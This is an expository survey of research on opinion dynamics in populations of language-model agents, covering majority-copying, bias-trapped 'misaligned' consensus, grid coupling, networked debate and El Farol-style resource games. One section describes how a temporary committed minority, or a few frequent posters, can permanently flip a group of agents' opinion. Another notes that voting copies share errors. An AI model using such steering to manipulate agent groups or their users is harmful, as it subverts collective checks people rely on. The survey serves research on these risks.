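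As a group grows, this threshold rises, while the majority force of most models falls. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. De Marzo and colleagues illustrated this limit with 150 Llama 3 agents. Whenever a group was not unanimous after ten rounds, they split it by opinion and ran each part separately. The splitting continued until the parts were small enough to agree, and one part with 25 agents did so quickly.

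A group above its critical size can still have a large majority. At the critical size for Llama 3, about 30 agents, the threshold is a majority force of 1.7, at which about 96% of a settled group is on the same side. Such a group still has two attractors, each with a few dissenters. The attractors disappear only when β falls below 1, and *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* uses this second criterion for its own measurements of six models:

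| Model | Size at which unanimity fails, De Marzo and colleagues | Size at which the majority disappears, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3 in the first study, 3.3 in the second) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | no limit found |
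| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit found |

According to the second study, its method overestimates β in small groups, but much of the difference between the columns comes from the criterion. For example, DeepSeek-chat's majority force stayed at about 1.9 at every group size, so it has a critical size of e^3.8, or about 45 agents, by the first criterion and none by the second. Both results are correct, because a very large DeepSeek group should keep about 97% of its members on one side but practically never become unanimous.

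### Why the majority force falls

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the decline to the difficulty of reading long lists. The models it tested followed a 75% majority at every group size, but some followed weaker majorities less reliably as the list grew. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the exact count for each opinion, its majority force no longer fell with group size. Adding the counts did not change the behaviour of DeepSeek-chat, whose majority force had not fallen without them.

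But a control test in the same paper complicates this explanation. When the prompt asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, it was no less accurate on longer lists, so it could evidently find the majority. De Marzo and colleagues had also tested counting on sequences in which 40 to 60% of the letters were k. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo named the more frequent letter 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was far worse at following majorities.

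A better explanation may be that models can identify a weak majority when asked to, but don't always do so when asked only which opinion they support. Giving them the count means they no longer have to work out the majority themselves. If this is right, a small change to the prompt could lead a large group with no shared opinion to agree on one and then rarely change it.

### Groups held against their own bias

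Real opinions seldom appeal equally to a model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026) used the same procedure with nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were as harmless as pizza and pasta. The researchers did not swap the names of the opinions, because they wanted to measure the bias as well. An agent's probability of choosing the first opinion was

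(1 + tanh(β(m + h))) / 2,

where a positive h favours the first opinion and a negative h the second.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups moved to self-identification and others did not. When 90% started there, nearly every group stayed there, against its members' own bias. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to self-identification. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always ended up favouring renewable energy.

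The paper calls a group that stays on the disfavoured side "misaligned". Whether this is possible depends on β and h. On the graph of the next agent's average choice against m, a bias shifts the curve sideways. As the bias grows, the stable state on the disfavoured side moves closer to the unstable state next to it. The two merge when the curve only touches the diagonal. Its slope there is 1, which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β) and a maximum bias of

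h_max = √(1 − 1/β) − arctanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β.

At β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. An agent with that majority force and bias would choose its favoured opinion 74% of the time if the group were evenly split, and this is about the strongest preference that a large majority can override. With a bias of 0.2, a large group that starts with 95% against the favoured opinion settles at about 94% against. With a bias of 0.3, the group slowly returns to its favoured opinion. If all the agents updated at once, the share against would fall to 92%, 89% and 88% in the first three rounds, and the favoured opinion would have the majority after eleven.

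The researchers placed every combination of model and opinion pair on a map of β and h. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs lay in the region where a group can stay on the side its bias disfavours. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the map, the researchers took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The region's calculated boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed there from those whose groups moved to the favoured side.

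The boundary is more reliable than any one pair's position on the map. Five wordings of the prompt all gave curves of the same shape, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. A developer who rewords a prompt might therefore create or remove a trapped state without noticing.

### Pushing a group and letting go

In the same paper, researchers tested whether a temporary committed minority could have a lasting effect. They added 35 agents who always supported biological sex classification to 50 ordinary Gemma agents who had settled on self-identification. The ordinary agents switched to biological sex classification and still supported it after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, because that pair of opinions has no attractor on the disfavoured side.

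The agents have no memory and the model's weights do not change, so the only record of the push is the list of current opinions. Each agent sees a majority for the new opinion and joins it, which keeps the majority in place for the next agent.

The paper also gives a formula for the number of committed agents needed. If there are z committed agents for every ordinary one, the average opinion M of the whole group satisfies

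M = (tanh(β(M + h)) + zs) / (1 + z),

where s is +1 or −1 depending on which side the committed agents support. For 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and no bias, the tipping point is 10 committed agents. If the group has a bias of 0.1, it takes 15 to push it away from its favoured opinion but only 6 to bring it back. The agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few members who post very often could have the same effect as a larger minority.

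The researchers traced the full hysteresis loop by going from 30 committed agents on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of committed agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it before. However, the group had only 50 steps to adjust at each level, and each step was one agent's update. Each agent therefore updated about once per level, so some of the loop's width may come from the group lagging behind. This lag is unlikely to explain most of the width, because the measured tipping points clustered around the calculated ones. The change that lasted after all the committed agents left is better evidence of a second attractor than the loop is.

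### How long before a group changes its mind

All these switches were induced, and neither study measured how long a settled group takes to switch on its own. De Marzo and colleagues stopped their runs at unanimity, and the later paper's methods report only where groups ended up, not how long they stayed there.

Based on the fitted curve, the exponential factor in the switching time is about 10^7 for 50 agents with β = 2 and no bias. Such a group should keep its opinion for at least ten million rounds, or 500 million calls to the model. This estimate is an extrapolation and is very sensitive to errors in β. The factor is about 10^5 at β = 1.8 and 10^9 at β = 2.2.

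Even a small bias changes the picture. The same formula gives these factors for 50 agents with β = 2:

| Bias h | Leaving the disfavoured opinion | Leaving the favoured opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| 0.1 | about 3,000 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 0.2 | about 7 | 2 × 10^17 |

Most spontaneous switches in biased groups should therefore be one-way returns to the favoured opinion. These figures also show that the map of trapped states gives little indication of how long a trap lasts. A pair of β and h values with a bias of 0.2 lies inside the trapped region, but a group of 50 would probably escape within tens of rounds. For 500 agents with the same values, the factor is about 3 × 10^8, so pairs close to the boundary may trap large groups even when small groups escape quickly in tests.

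The estimate depends on what agents do when nearly everyone agrees. At β = 2, the curve implies that an agent goes against a unanimous group 1.8% of the time. If a real model always repeats a unanimous opinion, the group can never leave it, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. This would take little compute to check by showing the model a unanimous list 10,000 times. A search for switches should use a model with a weaker majority force. At β = 1.7, a group of 30 has a factor of only about 340, so 100,000 calls might be enough to record a switch.

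The exponential law also requires the agents' errors to be independent, and in these experiments they probably are. Most of the randomness probably comes from the lists the agents read, since the program renames and reorders the agents before every update. If the random choice of words were the main source of noise, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should have made the agents much more erratic, but it hardly changed the fitted curves. A model can answer almost deterministically and still respond differently to two lists with the same majority. If all the agents read one list in the same order, that order could mislead many of them at once, and their errors would not be independent.

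A falling majority force can also end a shared opinion without causing a switch. Suppose β is 1.7 in a group of 30, 1.1 in a group of 100 and 0.9 in a group of 200. The group of 30 has two attractors with about 96% agreement and seldom moves between them. In the group of 100, only about 75% of the agents agree, and the factor has fallen to about 2, so the majority changes sides easily. The group of 200 has no lasting majority. A slight lead still drifts from one opinion to the other, but these changes are not switches because neither side is an attractor. A long record of m would show the difference, since its values would cluster around two points in the groups of 30 and 100 and around zero in the group of 200.

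Newer models may not have this problem. In the 2026 paper's tests of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500, and the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups of these models should therefore keep both attractors and take much longer to leave either one.

### Why size has the opposite effect in the naming game

In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, larger groups were less likely to agree, whereas larger groups in the naming game agreed more predictably. Flint and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agents can see. An agent in the naming game remembers at most five encounters, so the length of its prompt doesn't depend on the size of the group. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, each agent sees a list of everyone's opinions, which grows with the group. If the longer list weakens an agent's response to the majority,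 adding agents changes the rule each agent follows.

The studies also measured different things. Flint and colleagues measured how often a group chose its favoured word, an outcome that becomes more certain in larger groups because chance averages out. De Marzo and colleagues measured whether the group became unanimous. They made the two opinions equally attractive, so larger groups would not have favoured one side more consistently, even if the majority force had remained constant.

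Their rules for counting agreement differ too. The 98% rule in the naming game allows about one dissenter per hundred agents. A group that follows the majority with a constant β of 2.5 would pass this test at any size, because less than 1% of its agents dissent, but it would fail the unanimity rule above about 150 agents. Some of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how the researchers measured agreement.

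Limiting what each agent sees would separate these explanations. If every agent saw the opinions of 20 randomly chosen members, the list would no longer grow with the group, and the majority force should stop falling. Sampling would add some noise, but large groups should keep a stable majority if the noise does not lower the effective β below 1.

### Do more capable models agree in larger groups?

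De Marzo and colleagues report that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compare the result with Dunbar's number, a disputed limit of about 150 to 200 on the relationships a person can maintain. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* concludes that AI has its own Dunbar number, which is about 1,000 for the best models tested.

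The trend rests on a few old models and has an exception. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but its critical size was about 80, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only a lower bound, because the researchers tested no groups larger than 1,000. Dunbar's number also measures something different, because it doesn't come from experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two letters.

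Newer evidence suggests that capable models follow majorities more consistently, but it falls well short of supporting an exponential law. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* found no decline in the majority force of Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. In the 2026 study of bias, the larger of two models from the same family usually had the stronger majority force, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families.

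Following the majority is also a limited kind of coordination. De Marzo warns in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) against reading the results as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. Dolan also describes a related experiment in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models always answered correctly alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that other participants had chosen it. They conformed more to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". The majority force therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes the other agents, as well as on the model's ability.

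A stronger majority force also makes a group harder to change. De Marzo and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo groups reached agreement about as fast as the majority-copying model does at β = 3.75. For 50 agents, the factor in the switching time is more than 10^25 at that value, compared with 10^7 at β = 2. If the fitted curve holds near unanimity, a group of capable models will agree within a few rounds and then almost never leave that agreement unless something outside the group changes.

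## Language models on a grid and in discussion: influence or shared bias

Copies of one language model can agree because they influence one another, or because they share a bias and each gives the answer it would have given alone. Only influence can give a group several attractors, meaning stable states it can settle into. A group that agrees purely because of a shared bias has only one such state, so it cannot switch to another.

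### How to tell influence from shared bias

Suppose two groups of 100 agents repeatedly answer "yes" or "no". One consists of followers, who have no preference and copy the majority with a force of β = 1.5. The other consists of loners, who ignore each other and say "yes" 93% of the time. If the followers happen to settle on "yes", about 93 agents say "yes" in both groups. Watching for longer hardly helps to tell the groups apart, because the count typically varies by similar amounts, about 3.3 among the followers and 2.6 among the loners.

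Starting both groups at a unanimous "no" distinguishes them. The loners have a "yes" majority within a round, while the followers stay at about 93% "no" for roughly 100,000 rounds. Another test, which takes less computation, is to vary the answers a single agent sees from the others and check whether its own answer changes.

Flint and colleagues found that some naming-game groups agreed on the word their members had initially liked less. This is also evidence of influence, because a shared initial preference cannot explain it by itself.

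### Agents on a grid

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to their neighbours on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. At each step, a program picks one agent at random, lists the "yes" or "no" states of its four nearest neighbours and asks the agent which state it would like. The prompt contains no topic and no reward. The grids had 10 to 24 agents per side for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, and up to 35 per side, or 1,225 agents, for Mistral 7B. Altogether, the models gave about a billion replies.

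At low decoding temperatures, most agents on a grid soon gave the same answer. To find out why, De Nobili fitted the probability p of a "yes" with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2(B + Jk),

where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours. The coupling J measures influence and B measures bias. This is the majority-copying rule applied to four neighbours, with β = 4J.

In all three models the bias was much larger than the coupling. Llama had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its bias there was about 2.8, eight times as large. The formula turns these values into probabilities:

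| Neighbours with the preferred answer | Llama's chance of giving that answer | The same coupling without bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 of 4 | 98.5% | 20% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 4 of 4 | 99.98% | 94% |

A Llama agent therefore nearly always gives its preferred answer, even when all its neighbours give the other one. Four unanimous neighbours can outweigh the bias only if the bias is less than four times the coupling. In the units used for fully informed groups, Llama's bias is about 2. That is nearly twenty times the largest bias at which such a group, with the same majority force, would still have a second stable state.

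Even without the bias, agents on a large square grid would keep a common opinion only if the coupling were above about 0.44. At 0.35, they would form shifting patches a few agents wide.

The other two models were even less responsive. Phi-4-mini's coupling was close to zero at every temperature, and its bias fell from about 2.7 to almost nothing by a temperature of 0.3. Mistral's coupling was between 0.1 and 0.2, though with large uncertainty, and its bias persisted over the whole temperature range.

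The experiment also produced false attractors. In half the runs, De Nobili swapped the two words, so that "yes" counted as −1 instead of +1. At a temperature of 0.45, the average opinion in the Llama runs clustered around +0.8 and −0.8, as it would in a group with two attractors. But all the runs with normal labels were on one side, and all the runs with swapped labels were on the other.

Group-level statistics can mislead in other ways. In a two-dimensional magnet, the peak in the fluctuations grows as L^1.75, where L is the side length of the grid. De Nobili measured the same exponent for Phi-4-mini, although its agents hardly respond to one another, and considers the match a coincidence. If the agents had no influence on one another, the peak should not grow at all, so either the fit missed some influence or the runs differed from one another.

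Differences between runs could explain most of Mistral's peak. On a grid of side 20, its average opinion was near +1 with normal labels and −0.5 with swapped ones. If the largest grid behaved the same way, pooling the two sets of runs would alone produce a peak of about 64, while De Nobili measured about 80. A preference for one word can't explain why the two averages differ in size, because swapping the words should only reverse the sign. The direct measurements of how agents answer their neighbours are therefore better evidence than the peaks.

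De Nobili concludes that when bias dominates, agreement among copies is worth no more than one agent's answer repeated many times. In a system that checks answers by having copies vote or debate, fifty copies with the same wrong preference will agree, and asking more copies will not expose the mistake.

The result may not extend far beyond this prompt. De Marzo and colleagues also found an unusually strong preference between "yes" and "no". In De Nobili's preliminary trials, other prompts dramatically changed the balance between coupling and bias. The three models are small and no longer recent. A grid of agents choosing between neutral letters would be a better test for two attractors.

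### Communities that exchange reasons

An agent that ignores a bare "no" may change its mind when given a reason. El and colleagues ran discussions in which each agent had friendly and unfriendly contacts, whose latest messages arrived in separate inboxes. In every round, each agent voted five times on the question, and the average of those votes was its opinion. It then wrote a message giving its position and one reason for it. Some communities discussed mathematics problems with two possible answers and others discussed political statements. The agents in a community shared a model but had different personas, so their biases could differ too.

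Each agent also answered once before it read any messages, which showed what it would choose alone. These private opinions were mostly weak, but they grew stronger over the rounds, and the communities moved towards consensus or split into opposing camps. A shared bias should already have appeared in the private answers, so this growth is evidence of influence. El and colleagues also report that different networks led to consistently different discussions of the same question, which private preferences cannot explain because they don't depend on the network.

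Some of the growth might still come from agents reading more text about the question, whichever side it supports. Giving every agent the same balanced set of messages would measure this effect.

The histories of individual agents are weaker evidence of influence. In most settings, the largest group was the agents that never changed sides, and the next largest was those that changed more than twice. Agents that ignored their messages could produce the same pattern. An agent with a strong preference would never change sides, and one that tossed a coin in each round would change more than twice in 86% of eight-round discussions.

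El and colleagues then fitted a model adapted from the physics of magnets. Each agent has a bias, which depends on its persona and the question, and is also influenced by its contacts. Friendly contacts pull it towards their opinion and unfriendly ones push it away. In the textbook version of such a model, agents follow the majority-copying rule with F/T in place of βm, where F is the total pressure on the agent and T is a temperature. Suppose three friendly contacts and one unfriendly contact, each with a strength of 1, all say "yes" to an unbiased agent. Then F is 2, and the agent says "yes" 98% of the time at T = 1 but only 73% of the time at T = 4.

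The fitted model used only agents' opening opinions to predict their later ones, and it did so better than all the standard methods El and colleagues tried. It also worked on kinds of network they had not used to fit it.

An unbiased community of this kind stays undecided above a critical temperature, which corresponds to the threshold β = 1 in the majority-copying model. El and colleagues place their communities below the critical temperature, which fits the growing conviction they observed.

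A large enough bias leaves a community with one attractor instead of two, even below the critical temperature, as in the majority-copying model. El and colleagues found that discussions of political statements often drifted to the right, which suggests that the agents share a bias. In discussions of mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong one did.

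An unequal pull works like a bias. Suppose each contact with the correct answer adds 1.5 to the pressure towards it, while each contact with the wrong answer subtracts 0.5. This is the same as an equal pull of 1 in either direction, plus 0.5 towards the correct answer from every contact. The bias therefore grows with the number of contacts and is absent when an agent answers alone. It should make a wrong consensus easier to leave than a correct one, and if it is strong enough, a wrong consensus will not be stable.

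One could test for a second attractor by starting the same community twice with opposite opening majorities, keeping the personas, question and network unchanged. The main runs started from the agents' private opinions, so they were not designed to make this comparison.

### Decoding temperature and fitted temperature

The two experiments use the word "temperature" for different things. Decoding temperature is the number by which the program divides the language model's scores for possible next words before drawing one. A low setting makes the model stick to its most likely answer. De Nobili varied it from 0.05 to about 3.2.

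The "social temperature" in El and colleagues' fitted theory is a parameter that describes how unreliably agents give in to social pressure, whatever the source of the unreliability. Doubling it along with every pull and bias leaves all predictions the same, so its scale is arbitrary and only its value relative to the critical temperature is meaningful.

Changing one temperature does not necessarily change the other by the same amount. Two agents with almost no decoding noise may still answer differently because they have read differently worded messages, and this difference would appear as noise in a model that tracks only opinions. This may be why decoding temperature made so little difference in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments.

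On De Nobili's grid, a higher decoding temperature weakened both coupling and bias. Two attractors require strong coupling and little bias, so changing the temperature alone is unlikely to produce them. Changing the words or the prompt is more promising, because that can reduce the bias without weakening the coupling.

### Who sees whom

If agents agree purely because of a shared bias, changing which agents see each other's opinions should make no difference. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that the network affected how fast agents agreed much more than what they agreed on. They compared discussions on various networks with the DeGroot model, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its contacts' opinions. Agents in that model settle on an average of their opening opinions,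 with more weight given to better-connected agents.

The language-model agents usually reached consensus, and their disagreement shrank exponentially at a rate closely related to the rate predicted from the network. But what they agreed on depended mainly on the subject and the model's biases, and very little on their opening opinions.

A small change to the DeGroot rule reproduces this combination. Suppose each new opinion is 90% the average of the contacts' opinions and 10% a preference that all agents share. The contacts still draw the agents together, but the group also moves towards the shared preference, and after 20 rounds 12% of its original distance from that preference remains. The group has only one attractor because the shared bias determines where the agents settle, even though they influence one another strongly.

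Two preprints from October 2026, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* and *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, appear to disagree. The distinction between speed and outcome may help reconcile them, because a network can strongly affect how quickly a group agrees but have little effect on the opinion it reaches.

Quick agreement can be a disadvantage when a group is searching for the best solution. In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, Zomer and De Domenico (2026) had language-model agents look for the best value of a mathematical function. They compared the agents with particle swarm optimisation, a method in which particles move towards the best points that they and their contacts have found. Individual agents made better decisions than individual particles, but their tendency to agree and to exploit patterns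 could make the group settle on an answer too early. Changing the network that connected the agents reduced this problem, though the group then typically settled more slowly than the particles.

De Domenico writes in the newsletter *Complexity Thoughts* that connected agents could find the best solution more reliably than isolated ones, but only if the network preserved enough diversity. This difference is evidence of influence, because copies that merely reasoned alike would do equally well with or without links. Fewer links give different parts of a group time to explore different solutions before one spreads to everyone. Once all the agents are searching near the same poor solution, they probably have little reason to look elsewhere.

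Zomer and De Domenico also used a version of Schelling's segregation model, in which agents move to live near others like themselves. Replacing the classic particles with language-model agents did not by itself change the overall pattern, but distinct behaviour appeared when agents interacted locally and favoured contacts similar to themselves.

### Whether equilibrium physics applies

The barrier formula for the switching time in the majority-copying model comes from equilibrium physics. It assumes detailed balance, meaning that in the long run a group moves from any arrangement of opinions to any other as often as it moves back. Under this assumption, each arrangement has an energy, and the switching time depends on the energy barrier between two stable states. No such energy exists if the group tends to pass through a cycle of arrangements in one direction.

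On the grid, where agents update one at a time, detailed balance is simple to check. If an agent responds only to how many of its neighbours say "yes", detailed balance holds only if each additional "yes" raises the log-odds that the agent says "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. De Nobili's formula assumes these equal increases. It leaves out the possibility that an agent also responds to the order in which the prompt lists its neighbours. De Nobili raises this possibility and lists direct tests of detailed balance as future work.

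De Nobili offers indirect evidence against equilibrium. Grids with an odd number of agents per side gave different results from even ones, especially for Llama, so the published analysis uses only even grids. This evidence is not conclusive, because odd and even grids can also behave differently at equilibrium if neighbours prefer to differ. A grid with joined edges can form a chessboard pattern, in which all neighbours differ, only if its sides are even.

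El and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents updating at different times, to check whether simultaneous updating had affected the outcome, and got similar results. They also made every tie mutual, a symmetry that equilibrium models need. Without it, if one agent wants to agree with another that wants to disagree with it, the two can keep changing their opinions forever.

A fitted rule can predict opinions well over eight rounds even if no energy function exists. Eight rounds are also too few to observe the rare events that make a settled group switch. A group without detailed balance can still have attractors and leave them by chance, as simulated flocks do. But the equilibrium formula may then give the wrong switching time, so researchers would have to measure that time in long runs.

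## Identical agents competing for a scarce resource

Agents competing for parking spaces do better when they choose different ones, unlike agents that need to agree on a name, which all gain by making the same choice. Being identical is a handicap in this kind of competition, because the reasoning that leads one agent to a space leads all the others there too.

### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994, using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with live music on Thursdays. An evening there is pleasant unless more than about 60% of potential visitors come. Everyone decides at the same time, knowing only how many came in earlier weeks. A forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

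In the early simulations, people forecast attendance using different rules, such as last week's figure or the average over the past month, and judged the rules by their results. Attendance then fluctuated around 60% (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*).

### Two charging stations

Suppose 100 identical electric cars choose each evening between two charging stations with 60 places each. All of them can charge as long as neither station gets more than 60 cars. Every car switches stations if the one it chose the evening before had more than 60.

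If 61 cars arrive at the first station and 39 at the second, all 61 move, and the next evening all 100 are at the second station. The evening after that, all 100 are back at the first, and they alternate like this forever without any chance event or outside cause. But if they had started with 55 at one station and 45 at the other, none would ever have moved. The same rule therefore has two kinds of attractor, a steady split and a cycle.

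Now suppose each car at an overloaded station tosses a coin and moves only if it lands heads. If all 100 start at one station, about 50 stay, and the chance that either station is overloaded the next evening is only about 3.5%. Once neither station is overloaded, the cars stop moving. With 1,000 cars and 600 places at each station, the chance of an overload falls to about 2 in 10 billion. Independent noise makes a group switch in a coordination game, but here it stops the switching, and does so more reliably in larger groups.

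But the probability of moving has to suit the size of the overload. If the first station has only 61 cars and half of them leave, the second ends up with about 70. Half of those then go back, and the stations keep taking turns as the busier one, with about 67 cars, typically for around ten evenings, until the cars happen to split acceptably. Each car at a station with n cars should instead move with probability (n − 50)/n, so that about 50 stay. That probability is one half for 100 cars but only 18% for 61.

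The coin tosses must also be independent. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula for N agents that each choose an option with probability p. If the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the number choosing that option has variance

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For the 100 cars, a correlation of 0.05 raises the typical deviation from 5 cars to 12. If the distribution remains roughly bell-shaped, the chance of an overload rises from 3.5% to nearly 40%. With 1,000 cars, the chance of an overload is hardly any lower, so adding agents no longer helps much.

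### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified El Farol into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible record of the last M winning sides. The player uses whichever of its strategies has the best score so far.

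The players learn in the same way but have different tables. If they had the same tables, they would all choose the same side in every round and lose.

How well players avoid one another depends on α = 2^M/N, the number of possible records of the last M rounds divided by the number of players, N. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026) puts the critical value of α at about 0.34. Below that value, players move in crowds because there are too few different tables for them all. Above it, the group's behaviour becomes frozen and predictable. For 101 players, α is 0.08 if they remember three rounds, 0.32 if they remember five and 0.63 if they remember six.

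If all 101 players tossed coins, about 46 would win in an average round, and at most 50 can win. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players do better than coin tossing when the number of tables they hold in total roughly matches the number of substantially different tables available. Up to that point, a longer memory probably helps mainly by making the players more different from one another.

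### Johnson's experiment

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested a similar game with language models. Seven agents competed for a resource with one to six places, over 500 rounds and 20 repetitions. Johnson repeated some tests with 11 and 15 agents. The agents used six small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose these models because they could run in a car or a medical device without an internet connection.

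In each round, an agent's model reads a string of digits showing how many agents asked for a place in recent rounds. It assigns a probability to each possible next digit. A program adds up the probabilities of all digits that do not exceed the number of places, which gives P, the forecast chance that demand will fit. The agent then asks for a place with probability

pP + (1 − p)(1 − P),

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, one with p = 0 does the opposite, and one with p = 0.5 tosses a fair coin whatever the forecast. If demand fits, agents that asked gain a point and those that held back lose one. If demand is too high, the points are reversed.

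Johnson varied four factors:

- **Scarcity** is the number of places relative to the number of agents.
- **Model diversity** means that the agents run on different models.
- **Individual learning** lets each agent adjust its disposition in small random steps.
- **Group formation** sorts agents with similar dispositions into "tribes". An agent whose loyalty to its tribe falls too low moves to the one that best matches its disposition.

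When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, identical agents without learning overloaded it least and identical agents with learning overloaded it most. Diverse agents with learning also did badly, though group formation helped them. When there was room for more than about 60% of the agents, diverse agents with learning almost never overloaded the resource, and group formation made them do slightly worse. In the test with 15 agents, group formation reduced overloads by 12 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents, but increased them by 9 points when there was room for 67%.

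The seven agents usually split within about 50 rounds into three that followed their forecasts, three that opposed them and one on its own. Johnson argues that this split limits how much demand can vary. If the agents within each bloc move together, the variance grows with the sum of the squared bloc sizes, which is 49 for a single bloc of seven but 19 for blocs of three, three and one. Smaller blocs cause fewer overloads when places are scarce. When places are plentiful, even blocs of three make demand vary more than it would if the agents acted separately.

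### How far the results support the title

Much of the reversal between scarcity and abundance follows from the set-up. The agents' initial dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If all the models make the same forecast, the formula makes half the agents ask for a place on average, regardless of the forecast or the number of places. Johnson reports that in the groups with tribes, about three or four of the seven agents kept asking even when there was room for more.

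Agents that toss fair coins also ask half the time. The binomial formula gives their overload rate, and that of Johnson's baseline, in which each agent asks with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents:

| Places for seven agents | Overload with the baseline | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

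Agents that flip fair coins do worse than the baseline when places are scarce and better when they are plentiful. The crossover comes when there are about half as many places as agents, as in Johnson's experiment, and it doesn't require intelligence, learning or tribes. With five places, overload is low, but one or two places usually stay empty.

The baseline and the result for identical agents with learning are both calculations. Johnson never ran a population of identical language models, so the experiment cannot show whether copies of one model do better or worse than a mixture of different models.

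The claim that some individuals "profit handsomely" also calls for caution, because an agent wins a point by holding back during an overload. With one place, agents that followed their forecasts in groups with tribes won in 84% of rounds. The resource was overloaded in 92% of rounds, so an agent that never asked for the place would have won in 92% without ever using it.

The "intelligence" in the title refers mainly to features Johnson added around the models. For evidence about more capable models, Johnson cites the study with Mori, which used three or four agents and commercial models since replaced by newer ones. With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31% if each agent had independently tossed a coin.

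Mori and Johnson warn that these runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities described in the prompts. Those personalities could matter more than model size. With three agents and one place, the overload rate was 25% when the prompts described every agent as cautious and 89% when they described every agent as optimistic. The optimists caused overloads because they asked for the place about 90% of the time, not because they synchronised, as their choices were almost uncorrelated.

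The study's figures also seem to conflict. In its four-agent runs with large models, if at least three agents caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But the study classifies 19 of the 20 agents in those runs as a type whose 42 members took part in overloads in 21% of rounds on average. The 72.5% and 21% figures can both be right only if they come from different runs.

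Together, the two studies show that adding features to agents can increase overloads, but they provide little evidence that greater intelligence itself makes agents do worse.

### Whether language models cycle, settle or take roles

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) provides a better test of identical agents. Ten copies of a small Qwen model with the same prompt played 20 rounds of the El Farol game, in which each agent chooses whether to go to a bar or stay home. An agent that went earned 10 if attendance was six or fewer and −2 if it was seven or more, while an agent that stayed home earned 1. All the agents saw the previous round's attendance, and attendance swung between too high and too low.

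When the agents could also see everyone's past choices, their total discounted earnings fell from 192 to 125. This was no better than if they had all stayed at home in every round, which the payoffs imply would have earned the group about 128. Six visitors to the bar in every round would have earned it about 820.

Ilami and Heydari adjusted the bar's capacity and the prompt in pilot runs until attendance oscillated, because other settings led everyone to stay at home. The experiment shows that attendance can oscillate when the agents are copies of one model, but not how common this is.

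Takata and colleagues placed twenty GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle, where they moved around and exchanged messages with nearby agents. The prompt gave the agents no goal, but those inside the bar learned from it whether the bar was comfortable. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold of 12 agents.

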